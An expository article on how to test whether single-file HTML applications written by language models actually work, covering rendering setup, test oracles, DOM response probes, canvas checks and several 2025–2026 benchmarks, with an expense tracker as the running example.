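# Testing whether single-file web applications written by language models work

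## What a single-file web application is and what it means for one to work

A single-file web application is one HTML file that contains everything a small program needs to run in a browser: the markup for its text and controls, the styling, and the code that makes the controls do something. It needs no server of its own, and the user installs nothing. Language models now write such files routinely, so someone who asks a chat assistant for a budget sheet, a pendulum simulation or a card game can get the program itself. *MiniAppBench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws its 500 test tasks from queries on a single platform with more than ten million generations.

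A file like this can be valid code, open without an error and look finished, but still be broken. For example, an expense tracker might let the user add expenses with a name, an amount and a category, filter them by category, and delete them. It also shows the total of the expenses currently listed. Even a useful application about as small as this can go wrong in many ways.

### Markup, styling and code

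HTML gives the page its structure, which consists of a heading, three input fields, an "Add" button, a list and a line for the total. CSS sets fonts, colors and layout. JavaScript is the programming language that makes the page react. MDN's *What is JavaScript?*, part of Mozilla's documentation for web developers, illustrates these roles with a single button. HTML creates the button and labels it with a player's name, CSS gives it a color and rounded corners, and JavaScript makes a click open a prompt for a new name and then change the label. Without the JavaScript, the button would look the same but do nothing when clicked, whereas without the CSS it would be ugly but still work.

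In a single-file application, the CSS is usually in a style element and the JavaScript in a script element, both inside the HTML. All of it runs in a browser tab on the user's computer.

When the browser opens the file, it parses the HTML into a tree of objects in memory, called the Document Object Model or DOM, and displays the page from that tree, as MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)* explains. Scripts can read the tree, add or remove elements, and change their text. The display updates to match, but the file on disk doesn't change. For example, the tracker's HTML may contain only an empty list, even though the DOM has three rows after a minute's use. Anyone who wants to know what the user sees therefore has to look at the DOM or the screen, not the source.

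A click reaches the code by way of an event. The browser fires a signal when something happens to an element (a click, a key press, the submission of a form), and if a script has registered a function for that signal, the browser runs it. MDN's *Introduction to events* calls such a function an event handler. In the tracker, the part that deals with deletion might look like this:

```js
let expenses = [];     // every expense the user has added
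let filter = "All";    // the category on view

function shown() {
  return expenses.filter(e => filter === "All" || e.category === filter);
}

function addDeleteButton(row, expense) {
  const button = document.createElement("button");
  button.textContent = "Delete";
  button.addEventListener("click", () => {
    expenses = expenses.filter(e => e !== expense);
    draw();            // rebuild the rows and the total from shown()
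  });
  row.appendChild(button);
}
```

Suppose the user clicks "Delete" beside Coffee. The browser fires a click event on that button and runs the handler. The handler replaces the list of expenses with one without Coffee, then calls `draw()`, which rebuilds the visible rows and the total. The application's state is what it currently holds and shows: the stored expenses, the active filter, the visible rows and the total. The click causes a transition from one state to another.

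The browser doesn't keep these pieces consistent with each other. If the model left out the call to `draw()`, Coffee disappears from the stored list but stays on the screen. If `draw()` rebuilds the rows but not the total, the page shows the right list with the wrong total. If the `addEventListener` call is missing, the button appears but does nothing. All of these versions look the same until someone clicks the button.

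### Operating the page from a program

A person or a program therefore has to click. A headless browser is a real browser that a program runs without a visible window. Chrome's headless mode was once a separate implementation but now shares its code with the ordinary browser (Kvitek, *Chrome Headless mode*). Headless Chrome can save a screenshot at a chosen window size and print the DOM after the page's scripts have run. For the tracker, that DOM is quite different from the HTML source.

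Playwright is a tool for driving browsers in this way. A test script finds an element, acts on it (clicks it, fills it in, picks an option) and then makes an assertion, a statement about the page that is either true or false. Playwright's *Writing tests* describes two conveniences that matter for generated pages. The tool waits until an element is ready before acting on it, and each test starts with the equivalent of a brand new browser profile, so expenses that one test leaves in storage do not turn up in the next. A check of the tracker's filter takes two lines:

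```js
await page.getByRole("button", { name: "Food" }).click();
await expect(page.getByTestId("total")).toHaveText("16.50");
```

### Why the usual tests for generated code do not carry over

Those two lines assume that the filter is a button labelled "Food", and that the total is in an element that has the test identifier "total" and contains exactly the text "16.50". A tracker with a drop-down menu and a line reading "Total: $16.50" does what the user wanted but fails the test on both the filter and the total.

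The best-known tests of code-writing models avoid this difficulty because the task specifies the interface in advance. HumanEval and MBPP, two early benchmarks, give the model a small programming problem whose answer is a function. The tester calls the function on some inputs and compares the results with the right answers. An expense tracker has no function that a tester can count on. It may contain one named `shown`, or `getVisible`, or none at all, and the user doesn't care. The user sees a screen with controls on it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that applications with different structures and different ways of interacting may all satisfy the same request. A test script with fixed clicks covers only the paths its author foresaw.

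Testers sometimes specify the interface in the request, but real users mostly don't. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) collected 369 real requests from traffic on a company's internal copy of Code Arena, a site where people choose between applications that different models have built for the same request. A language model labelled each request for clarity, and human annotators revised the labels. The final labels were 135 clear, 134 intermediate and 100 vague, so 63.4% of the requests were not fully specified. The median request was 105 characters long, and the shortest was seven.

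That share comes from one company's traffic, and it also depends on which queries a benchmark's makers keep. Zhang and colleagues removed vague queries and rewrote the rest to be explicit and self-contained, because they wanted to measure how well models build applications rather than how well they guess. That seems fair, but a good score on such tasks is weaker evidence of how well a model handles a request as short as "expense tracker".

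### The oracle problem

After a tester has found the filter, clicked it and read the total, something still has to decide whether the total is right. Software testers call whatever decides this an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats testing as a sequence of stimuli and observations, in which the tester does something to the system and then looks at what it does. An oracle accepts or rejects such a sequence. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behavior from incorrect behavior for a given input, and the survey describes it as much less well solved than the problem of generating inputs.

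They define two ways for an oracle to be good. Let *G* be an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and *D* the one the tester actually has. For a sequence *a* of actions and observations:

- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*: whatever it accepts really is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*: it accepts everything that is correct.

The assertion that the total reads exactly "16.50" is not complete, because it rejects "$16.50", which is also correct. But loosening it can make the oracle unsound. For example, a tester might delete Coffee while the Food filter is on, leaving only Lunch at 12.00, and then check only that "12.00" appears somewhere on the page. Lunch's row contains that text, so the check passes whatever the total is.

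Some oracles take almost no work to set up. Barr and colleagues call an oracle implicit when it relies on general knowledge, such as that a crash is almost always a fault, and needs no description of the particular program. An implicit oracle can't determine whether the total should be 16.50 or 19.50. The tester needs a statement of what the program is for to decide that, and if there isn't one, a person has to judge.

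When a language model writes tests by reading the generated file, the tests tend to describe what the file already does. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites work by Konstantinou and colleagues in which oracles from language models were prone to capture what a program did rather than what its author intended. In a follow-up, tests that a model generated from faulty code inherited the faults, and fault detection fell from 25% to about 14%. Those experiments used single functions, so the figures may not carry over to web pages, but the mechanism surely does. If the tracker's total ignores the filter, a model that reads the code can easily write a test that expects the unfiltered total of 19.50.

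The alternative is to base the tests on the request. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) had models write test oracles from plain-language requirements without showing them any code. The oracles matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program under test. Ma and Eisty also note that the problem is becoming more pressing as non-experts come to rely on generated code they cannot check themselves.

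Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies and found that just over half reach a verdict with no specification. They propose testing any such verdict by asking what one would point to in defending it. For the tracker, one could point to the sentence saying that the total is the sum of the entries shown. Without that sentence, it would be hard to call the tracker broken if the total stayed at 19.50 while someone browsed the Food entries, because plenty of people would want it to.

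With the sentence in place, correct behavior is a matter of arithmetic. Let the user enter three expenses: Lunch, 12.00, Food; Bus, 3.00, Travel; Coffee, 4.50, Food. The correct states are then these:

| Action | Entries shown | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Add all three expenses | Lunch, Bus, Coffee | 19.50 |
| Filter by Food | Lunch, Coffee | 16.50 |
| Delete Coffee, with the filter still on | Lunch | 12.00 |
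| Clear the filter | Lunch, Bus | 15.00 |

The order of the actions matters because Coffee is the second row under the Food filter but the third expense overall. A tracker that applies the filtered position to the full list deletes Bus instead, so Coffee stays on the screen and the total is 16.50 both before and after the filter is cleared. A tracker that deletes Coffee but fails to update the total also shows 16.50 right after the deletion, so at that point only the list distinguishes the two faults. If a tracker removes Coffee from the screen but not from the stored expenses, clearing the filter brings Coffee back and the total returns to 19.50.

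### Five questions, in order

Whether a single-file application works comes down to five questions, and it pays to take them in sequence.

1. Does the file load? The browser has to parse it and run its scripts without an error that stops them. Very little is enough to fail here. MDN gives the case of two swapped lines, where a script tries to attach a handler through a variable that does not exist yet. The browser reports an error and the button never works.
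2. Is its content visible? The form, the list and the total have to be on the screen where a person can read them. White text on a white background is present in the DOM and useless.
3. Do its controls respond? A click on "Delete" should change something.
4. Is the resulting state right? After the deletion under the Food filter, that means Lunch alone and a total of 12.00.
5. Does the whole meet the request? A tracker that adds and filters flawlessly but offers no way to delete an entry has not done what the user asked.

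The sequence matters because early failures cause later ones. A script that fails while the page loads can stop every control from working, and a tester who starts with the controls will report that one fault as several. Liu and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which an evaluation based only on the source code gives credit for features that users can't reach because a button on the entry page is broken.

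The later questions are also harder to settle. Checking loading takes little more than an implicit oracle. The same is mostly true of visibility and response, though they also require some knowledge of the application, since an empty list is correct when the tracker first opens but a fault once the user has added three expenses. Checking the state after an action requires a rule such as the one about the total. Judging the whole application requires interpreting what the user wanted, which is where reasonable people start to disagree.

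Early evaluations of generated web pages measured little beyond appearance. In work that began with Pix2Code in 2018, a model received a picture of a page and wrote code to reproduce it, and the score measured how closely the result matched the original in pixels, text or elements. This method suits tasks with an original to copy. Later benchmarks dropped the reference design but still judged the source code and the first rendering. Others began to run the page with test suites or fixed sequences of clicks, and many now use a browser agent, a language model that chooses what to click and type based on what it observes. The agent can test a page whose layout wasn't known beforehand. For example, it can add a task to a to-do list, mark it complete and check that it has left the list of active tasks. But the agent can also miss a button that is on the page, so a check may fail because of the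 agent's mistake rather than a fault in the application.

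## Loading and rendering the file under controlled conditions

Testers have to open a file in a browser to see whether it loads and whether its content is visible, and the result depends partly on how they set up the browser. An expense tracker that looks fine in a wide window can have its "Delete" buttons cut off at the right edge of a narrow one. It can also work with an internet connection but show nothing in a test environment without one. Before judging the application, the tester has to extract the file from the model's reply, open it the same way every time, and record what happens.

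### Getting the file out of the reply

A chat model usually puts an introductory sentence and some notes around its code, and it may add a second code block, such as five lines showing how to change the currency. *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,825 small visual programs, takes the last segment of HTML or SVG (a format for drawings) in the reply. This selects the corrected version when the model revises a draft, but it selects the wrong code when the last segment is the currency snippet. A safer rule is to take the last complete document, from its opening declaration to its closing tag.

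The closing tag matters because browsers repair broken HTML without showing an error. If the reply hits the model's length limit halfway through the script, the browser still displays the tracker's form but never runs the script. The tester sees a normal page with buttons that do nothing, and should record the truncated reply as the single cause of these failures.

In *RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), models build pages from a request and screenshots of other sites. The benchmark avoids extraction because the models work as agents and save the page under a fixed file name. It also keeps a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that links every verdict to the exact version tested.

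### Fixing the conditions

Each file needs a fresh browser profile, like the one Playwright gives each test. Otherwise, two expense trackers run from the same local address would share one list if both stored their entries under the obvious name "expenses".

The window size determines which layout the tester sees, because a page can change its layout for narrow screens. There is no standard size. *ArtifactsBench* uses 1024 by 768 pixels, while Wang and colleagues start at 1920 by 1080 and then measure at widths of 1280, 768 and 390, the last being roughly the width of a phone. Using one size for every page is enough to make results comparable, but it won't reveal a layout that breaks at another size.

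A fixed clock keeps results from depending on the day of the test. A tracker with a "This month" view would show different totals on March 31 and April 1. The tester should fix the date but leave the timers running, since a page that waits half a second before showing its content would otherwise never show it. *WebCraftBench* (Liu et al.) instead replaces timestamps in the recorded pages with placeholders before comparing them.

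A random seed is the starting value from which a program generates its "random" numbers, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Fixing the seed matters little for a tracker but a lot for a card game, where two runs would otherwise deal different hands. The tester can fix it by injecting a script that replaces the browser's random function with a seeded one before the page's own code runs. One seed produces only one deal, so the tester will probably miss a bug that appears in one shuffle out of ten unless they try several seeds.

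A time limit stops a file with an endless loop from holding up the other files. Benchmarks commonly combine a time limit with other controls. *MiniAppBench* (Zhang et al.), for example, uses fixed seeds, several window sizes and a 15-minute limit.

### Waiting until the page settles

A screenshot taken right after the file opens may catch the page before its script has drawn anything. It's better to wait until neither the DOM nor the screenshot has changed for half a second, when the page has probably settled. An animated page never settles, so the wait needs an upper limit, after which the tester takes the screenshot anyway and notes that the page was still moving. A fixed two-second pause would be simpler, but it's too short for some pages and longer than most need. Waiting for network traffic to stop doesn't help, because a self-contained file makes no requests.

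The whole procedure is short. The times in it are reasonable starting points, not standards.

```text
file = last complete HTML document in the reply
if there is none: return "no file"
save the file and its hash

open a new browser profile with a 1280 x 720 window
before the page's own code runs:
    fix the date, but let timers run
    replace the random function with a seeded one
    start recording script errors, console messages and requests
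apply the network rule stated in the prompt

open the file; give up after 30 s
every 0.5 s, for at most 10 s:
    stop waiting if the DOM and screenshot match the previous ones
save the screenshot, the DOM and the logs
if the page looks blank: run once more in a new profile
otherwise: take another screenshot at a width of 390
```

A tester has to start recording errors before opening the file, because the most serious ones tend to come first. Recording them in Playwright takes more than one listener, because uncaught script errors and console messages arrive as separate events. Playwright also counts a request that gets a "404 not found" reply as finished rather than failed, so a tester who records only failed requests will miss the 404.

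### Network access

Suppose a model writes the tracker with React, a popular library for building pages, and has the file fetch React from a public server. In an offline sandbox, the request fails. The tracker's script then stops at the first line that uses React, and the page contains only the empty element that the script should have filled. The screenshot is plain white, even though the same file works for a user with an internet connection.

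Whether this tracker has failed depends on whether the prompt said the test would be offline. If it didn't, the blank page is a tester failure, meaning one caused by the test rather than the application, and the score would partly measure whether the model happened to build for offline use. If it did, the application violates an explicit instruction, and the tester can fairly count the blank page against the model.

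Wang and colleagues tell models to submit a single HTML file and warn them that "grading renders the page offline". The models still have network access while they work, and they get a helper program that renders the draft and lists its console errors and any external requests it attempted. A model can therefore find out that its page depends on an outside server and fix it before submitting.

Allowing network access during the test is closer to what users experience, but it makes the result depend on other people's servers. A library's server may be down during the test, or the link may point to "the latest version", which changes. A compromise is to keep local copies of common libraries and serve those whenever a page requests them. The prompt must then list the available libraries.

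When a page is blank and the log contains a failed request, a second run with the network on usually identifies the cause. Missing stylesheets are easier to overlook. If the tracker loads its styling from a public server, the offline version still adds, filters and deletes correctly but appears unstyled, and a grader who sees only the screenshot will blame the model for the page's appearance.

### Detecting blank and half-loaded pages

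Liu and colleagues remove blank and partially loaded screenshots in *WebCraftBench* by measuring foreground density and edge density. A simple version of the two measures is:

- foreground density = pixels that differ clearly from the background color ÷ all pixels
- edge density = pixels where brightness changes sharply ÷ all pixels

A blank page has almost no foreground and almost no edges. A page that shows only gray placeholder boxes has plenty of foreground but few edges, because text produces most of the edges on a normal page. A page with only a small loading spinner has little of either.

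They use the filter to choose screenshots for judging appearance, where discarding a good one costs little. Failing an application on the same basis is riskier. A correct tracker with no expenses yet may be nine-tenths background in a large window. The tester should therefore set the cutoffs on pages known to be fine, including sparse ones, and compare the screenshot with the DOM:

| Screenshot | DOM | Likely explanation |
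|---|---|---|
| Blank | Almost empty | The script stopped before building the page, often because a library is missing |
| Blank | Text and controls present | The content is invisible, for example white on white or behind a cover |
| Content visible | Almost empty | The page draws on a canvas, an area of pixels that has no elements inside it |
| Spinner or gray boxes | "Loading..." or nothing | The page is still waiting, perhaps for a request that will never succeed |

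Neither source is enough alone. The DOM would pass the white-on-white tracker, and it would fail a perfectly good canvas game.

### What an error log can and cannot establish

An application can log a script error and still work, because an error stops only the piece of code in which it occurs. The tracker might fail to find a small icon, or throw an error while drawing a decorative chart, and still handle every expense correctly. Another tracker might also log just one error, but on its first line, and never display anything. Counting errors therefore isn't enough to judge whether an application works.

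Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoderBench*, an earlier benchmark with the same lead author as *WebCraftBench*, turn the log into a score from 0 to 100. They load the page, count its error-level console messages and divide by the length of the file:

- errors per thousand lines = 1,000 × errors ÷ lines
- score = 100 − 20 × errors per thousand lines, with a minimum of 0

The score depends on the number of errors divided by the program's length, so with one error, a 200-line tracker scores 0 and a 1,000-line tracker scores 80. This could happen even if the longer tracker shows a blank page and the shorter one only lacks an icon. Dividing by length makes some sense as a measure of code quality, since longer programs offer more opportunities for error, but it has little to do with whether the application works.

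A clean log is weak evidence too that the application works, because some bugs don't raise errors, such as a "Delete" button without a handler or a total that ignores the filter. If logging stops once the page has loaded, the log also won't include errors that only a click would trigger.

Code can even be written to hide its errors. JavaScript lets a programmer put risky code in a "try" block and say in a "catch" block what to do if it fails, but the "catch" block may be empty. Another *WebCoderBench* metric rewards functions that have these blocks and, by its description, checks only that they are present. A tracker that catches every error and does nothing about it could therefore score well on both error handling and console errors while losing the user's expenses.

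### Measuring source code and the first rendering

The console score is one of 24 metrics that *WebCoderBench* applies to pages built for 1,572 real user requests. About half of the metrics need a rendered page. Some use Lighthouse, Google's auditing tool, to measure loading speed and accessibility. One emulates a phone and subtracts a point for every pixel by which the page is too wide. Another measures wasted space by finding the largest rectangle of uniform gray in the screenshot. The remaining metrics use the source code to check syntax, test whether linked images and scripts exist, and count comments.

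This kind of measurement takes few resources, is repeatable, and catches faults that a person might not notice, such as a dead link or a page slightly too wide for a phone. But a language model scores the most important metric, whether the page has the functions the user asked for, by checking the HTML against a list without opening the page. Like any check of source code alone, this can credit a "Delete" button that does nothing. Liu and colleagues surveyed employees of a partner company on what they value in a generated application. Based on the 141 valid responses, having the requested functions had the largest weight of the nine perspectives, 13.8%.

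They also leave out pages that a metric can't score, including pages that never stop loading, instead of giving them zero. They argue that zeros would distort the averages and that the number of unscored pages doesn't differ greatly between models. For the Lighthouse performance metric, though, it ranged from 13 for one language model to 77 for another, or from 0.8% to 4.9% of the requests. Some of these cases are failures of the tool, but others are surely broken pages, and leaving those out favors the model that produced more of them. It would be better to rerun the unscored pages and report any that still can't be scored as a separate figure.

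### Screenshots over time, judged by checklist

*ArtifactsBench* opens each file in a headless browser and saves three screenshots to record how the page changes. According to the main text, it takes them before, during and after a scripted interaction, but the appendix on limitations describes screenshots at fixed intervals. The difference matters for a tracker because, without a click, all three screenshots would show the same empty form.

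A judge model that can read images then receives the request, the complete reply including its code, the screenshots, and a checklist of ten items written for that task. A language model drafts each checklist and people revise it. Each item is worth up to ten points. Half the items concern appearance and interaction, and the rest concern code.

To validate the judge, several front-end engineers scored the output of six models on 280 tasks without seeing the judge's scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues then took every pair of replies to the same task and counted how often the judge and the engineers preferred the same one. A coin toss would agree about half the time. The results for the strongest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were these:

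| Evidence given to the judge | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|
| Request, code and several screenshots | 90.95% |
| Request, code and one screenshot | 87.10% |
| Request and code only | 79.06% |
| Request and several screenshots, no code | 74.94% |

The last two figures come from a separate comparison, so small differences from the first two mean little. Still, the judge agreed with the engineers more often from code alone than from pictures alone. Much of its accuracy seems to come from reading code, which can also lead a judge to credit a button that doesn't work. The choice of judge also matters, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, reached only 71.34% with several screenshots.

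The benchmark's ranking of models was also close to that of WebDev Arena, a site where people vote between generated pages. Agreement was 94.4% on a measure based on how many places each model moves between the two rankings, compared with 69.4% for WebBench, an older benchmark. Rankings average over many tasks, so mistakes about individual pages can cancel out.

Neither figure measures how often the judge is right that an application works. The judge and the engineers can agree that one tracker is better than another when both are broken. Three screenshots also can't show some of what the checklists cover. For example, the template for writing the checklists includes a check for a response within 100 milliseconds of a click, which the judge could only guess from the code. The authors acknowledge that a few screenshots may miss faults in long sequences of actions, and they suggest checking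 state changes through the DOM.

### Capture scripts combined with browser measurements

For each of the 300 tasks in *RefCraft* (October 2026), a planning program reads the list of requirements and identifies up to eight page states that the judge needs to see. A script then scrolls, clicks and types to reach those states and takes screenshots, aiming for five to ten distinct ones. For each requirement, the script tries up to four controls that might be the right one and allows 900 milliseconds for the page to respond.

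Alongside the script, the program takes the same browser measurements of every page. It checks the layout at the narrower widths, how the DOM changes after clicks, and how the page handles awkward content. For the last of these, it empties suitable lists or fills them with 300 rows, inserts an unbroken 80-character word, and adds a mix of East Asian characters and emoji. In the tracker, the long word might push the amounts off the screen, and 300 rows might make the total hard to find. The program records any measurement that fails to run as missing, never as a pass.

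Of the 12,082 scored requirements, 1,540 are decided by measurements alone, and a vision model judges the rest on a scale from 0 to 3. Unlike the judge in *ArtifactsBench*, this model isn't given the page's code, so the tracker gets no credit for a delete function that users can't reach by clicking. The model must write down the expected value, the observed value and the difference before choosing a score.

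To test how much the measurements add, Wang and colleagues removed them and the record of actions, leaving the judge with only the screenshots. The judge then couldn't decide on nearly half of the core functions (437 of 918, up from 26), even though the script had taken the screenshots at well-chosen moments. The number of undecided individual requirements rose from 15 to 1,987 out of 7,608.

Ten web developers also assessed 100 of the pages. The table gives two measures of agreement. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. The measures use different formulas, so a small gap between the columns isn't meaningful.

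| Requirements | Among the developers | Evaluator and developers' median |
|---|---|---|
| Visual attributes, such as color | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Interaction | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Visual style | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| All | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The fixed limits cause the evaluator to miss some behavior. A tracker that shows a one-second "Saving..." message before adding an expense will seem not to respond within the 900-millisecond limit. Adding three expenses, filtering, deleting one and clearing the filter uses six of the eight available states, leaving only two for other tests. A change in the DOM also shows only that a click did something. A tracker that deletes Bus when the user clicks "Delete" beside Coffee may change the DOM just as much as a correct one. The evaluator relies on the vision model to detect the wrong row or total in a screenshot, and it agrees with the developers only moderately on interaction.

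## Detecting whether controls respond, including on canvas

A program can test whether a page's controls respond, for example by clicking a button and checking for a change. This test is weak because it doesn't show whether the change is correct, but it catches controls that do nothing, which are a very common fault, and requires no information about the page's layout or what each control is for.

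### How a response probe works

In *I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models build interactive demonstrations of research papers. The benchmark has 201 tasks in biology, chemistry, computer science, economics and human-computer interaction. A probe opens each application in a headless browser and takes these steps:

1. It lists the interactive elements on the rendered page, such as buttons, sliders, menus and text fields.
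2. It picks an action for each element according to its type. For example, it clicks a button, types into a text field and moves a slider to its midpoint.
3. It performs the action while a MutationObserver, a browser feature that reports changes to the DOM, is running.
4. It records a response if the observer reports at least one change.

Dai and colleagues define two rates:

- build success rate = applications that build ÷ all applications
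- interaction rate = applications in which at least one action changes the DOM ÷ all applications

The applications are React projects, which have to be compiled before a browser can run them. A single HTML file doesn't need compiling, so the nearest equivalent to a successful build is whether the file loads. The build rates may also include some repaired applications, because the main text describes a single attempt per task but the appendix allows up to five rounds of repair after a failed build.

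These are the results for some of the models in two of the fields, in percent:

| Model | Biology: build | Biology: interaction | Economics: build | Economics: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.6 | 66.3 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 100.0 | 51.9 | 97.5 | 34.1 |
| Gemini-3.1 | 90.2 | 47.8 | 87.5 | 29.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 95.1 | 36.6 | 72.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 100.0 | 13.4 | 100.0 | 15.1 |
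| Qwen-3-Max | 48.8 | 54.5 | 52.5 | 37.7 |

Newer models have replaced most of these, but the gap between the two rates is large. A page's appearance is a poor guide to whether its controls respond. One application by Kimi-K2.5 looks polished, with a slider, a scatter plot and a toggle, but none of its controls respond, while a much plainer page by GPT-5.4 works.

### What the interaction rate actually measures

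The formula as printed counts an application in full if at least one control responds. An expense tracker with a working "Add" button and nine dead controls would count as much as one whose ten controls all respond.

The published figures can't have come from that formula, though. The build rates imply 41 biology tasks, since 97.6% is 40 out of 41, but no whole number of applications out of 40 or 41 gives 66.3%. The mismatch is clearer for Qwen-3-Max. An application that doesn't build can't respond, yet the model's interaction rate in biology is 54.5% when only 48.8% of its applications built.

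The appendix doesn't resolve this. It repeats the definition of a response and calls both rates binary indicators. The caption of a chart in the main text is more helpful, because the chart sets the number of interactive elements against the number that responded and prints the interaction rate above each bar. The discussion also says that only a fraction of the elements respond. So the reported rate is almost certainly this one, calculated over the applications that built:

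- interaction rate as reported = elements that responded ÷ elements tested

GPT-5.4's 66.3% therefore means that about a third of the controls in its biology applications produced no change that the observer detected, not that a third of the applications were unresponsive. The paper doesn't say whether the rate pools all controls or averages over applications, which matters if one application has 50 controls and another has five.

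Leaving out failed builds favors models that fail often, as with the unscored pages in *WebCoderBench*. In biology, Qwen-3-Max scored 54.5% and Kimi-K2.5 scored 51.9%, but Qwen-3-Max built fewer than half of its applications, while Kimi-K2.5 built all of them. Multiplying each score by the model's build rate roughly corrects for this, giving 27% for Qwen-3-Max and 52% for Kimi-K2.5.

### What the probe gets wrong

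The expense tracker shows how the probe can err in both directions:

| What happens in the tracker | Probe records | Is the control sound? |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete" has no handler | No response | No |
| "Delete" has no handler, but a clock on the page ticks | Response | No |
| "Delete" beside Coffee removes Bus | Response | No |
| "Add" correctly ignores an empty form | No response | Yes |
| The name field accepts typed text | No response | Yes |

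The probe is right only in the first row. The clock causes a false response because the observer reports every change, whatever its cause. Animations and countdowns have the same effect. The wrong deletion passes because the probe, like the click measurements in *RefCraft*, counts any change to the DOM as a response.

The last row is less obvious. When a user types into an ordinary text field, the browser stores the text as the field's current value, which a MutationObserver doesn't track. The field works, but the probe detects no change until the user clicks "Add".

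An observer also reports only the kinds of change the tester asks for. Dai and colleagues list child elements, subtrees and attributes, but not text data. React often updates a number by editing the existing text in place, which is a change to text data. If their list is complete, a slider that only changes a displayed number could be counted as unresponsive, and the published interaction rates would be somewhat too low.

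Some controls don't exist when the page loads. The expense tracker has no "Delete" buttons when it opens because it has no expenses. A probe that lists the controls only once will never test deletion, so the probe should list them again after adding an expense.

Testers can remove most of the false responses from clocks by watching the page for a second without touching it. Anything that changes during that second doesn't count later:

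```js
function changedNodes(ms, action = () => {}) {
  return new Promise(resolve => {
    const changed = new Set();
    const observer = new MutationObserver(records =>
      records.forEach(r => changed.add(r.target)));
    observer.observe(document.body, {
      childList: true, subtree: true,
      attributes: true, characterData: true   // include text data
    });
    action();
    setTimeout(() => { observer.disconnect(); resolve(changed); }, ms);
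  });
}

const idle = await changedNodes(1000);
const after = await changedNodes(1000, () => button.click());
const responded = [...after].some(node => !idle.has(node));
```

This version clicks from inside the page to keep the code short. A real test should click through Playwright, because a click from inside the page reaches a button even when an invisible layer covers it. The idle second won't catch a message that appears once every ten seconds, so any surprising result is worth repeating.

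### Why canvas defeats the probe

Games and simulations often draw on a canvas because it's a fast way to show many moving things. The browser keeps only the resulting picture, with no elements for the shapes in it.

*A Taxonomy of Testable HTML5 Canvas Issues* (Macklon, Viggiato and colleagues, 2022) shows that drawing on a canvas can change the screen without changing the DOM. In its example, a five-line script draws a circle on an empty canvas 400 pixels wide and 200 pixels high. The circle appears on the screen, but the DOM still has one canvas element and its dimensions, as before. The paper also classifies 332 issue reports from open-source projects that use canvas. Visual problems were the largest group, at 35%, although many of them had causes elsewhere in the application.

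The probe therefore fails on canvas games in two ways. A "Start" button painted on the canvas isn't a DOM element, so the probe never lists it. Even if the probe clicks in the right place, the game may start without changing the DOM, in which case the probe records no response.

Pages that combine a canvas with other HTML elements can produce the opposite error. Suppose the tracker draws a pie chart of spending by category on a canvas. When the user deletes Coffee, the list changes and the probe records a response, even if the chart never updates.

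### Comparing pixels

The simplest remedy is to take a picture of the canvas before and after each action and calculate how much of it changed:

- changed share = canvas pixels that differ ÷ all canvas pixels

This works well for the pie chart, which should stay still until the expenses change, but badly for a game with drifting clouds and moving enemies, because the picture changes even when the player does nothing. *PlayCoder* (2026), a system that plays generated programs to test them, keeps the last three screenshots to distinguish an animation from a still screen.

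If the tester controls the clock and the random seed, a better test is to run the game twice from the same starting point, press the left arrow key in only one run, and compare the two pictures at the same moment. Any difference then comes from the key press, provided nothing else varies between the runs. To check this, the tester should first confirm that two runs without the key press produce identical pictures.

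A vision model can also compare the two pictures. In *PaperVoyager* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project by most of the same researchers, the probe acts on canvas regions as well as ordinary controls, and the model checks whether each action produced a visible change that fits the control's purpose. This method covers canvas and filters out some irrelevant changes, but the result depends on which changes the model detects.

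### Finding drawing errors on a canvas

Comparing a screenshot with a stored picture of the correct screen is a common way to find visual faults, but it fails in games that place objects at random. *Automatically Detecting Visual Bugs in HTML5 &lt;canvas&gt; Games* (Macklon, Antoszko and colleagues, 2022) shows two screenshots of a game in which a Viking catches logs. In the faulty one, a log is missing from the Viking's shoulders, but the random positions of other objects account for more of the difference between the screenshots.

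The method compares one object at a time. The game uses PixiJS, a drawing library that keeps a list of objects with their positions, sizes, rotations and image files. The test pauses the drawing and saves a screenshot and this list. For each object, it takes the original image, resizes and rotates it as the list specifies, and masks the parts that other objects cover. It then compares the result with the area of the screenshot where the object should appear.

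The researchers planted 24 visual faults in the game, six of each of four types, and ran the test ten times per fault. Whole-screen comparison detected the fault in 44.6% of the runs. It always detected a missing ship but detected a missing Viking in only one of ten runs. Comparing objects detected every fault in every run with three of the four similarity measures. With the simplest measure, the share of pixels that match exactly, it detected 75%.

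The 100% accuracy figure comes from one game that the researchers built themselves, and it covers only runs with a fault. They also set the cutoffs so that none of the fault-free test runs would raise an alarm. The results therefore provide little evidence about false alarms in other games. A more basic limit is that the method compares the screenshot with the object list but doesn't check the list itself. If a faulty rule puts the Viking in the wrong place and the game draws it there, the screenshot matches the list and the test passes. The method also needs image files, whereas many single-file games draw everything from circles and rectangles.

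### How well a vision model spots canvas faults

A vision model can look for visual faults in screenshots of a canvas application without its image files or a list of its objects. In *Exploring the Capabilities of Vision-Language Models to Detect Visual Bugs*, Macklon and Bezemer (2025) tested GPT-4o on 20 open-source canvas applications, including games, editors and data visualizations. They used 100 screenshots, with one fault-free screenshot and four with planted faults from each application. An answer that reported a fault counted as correct only if it described the fault accurately.

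| Information given with the screenshot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The application's README file | 29% |
| README and descriptions of fault types | 26% |
| README, descriptions and a fault-free screenshot | 39% |

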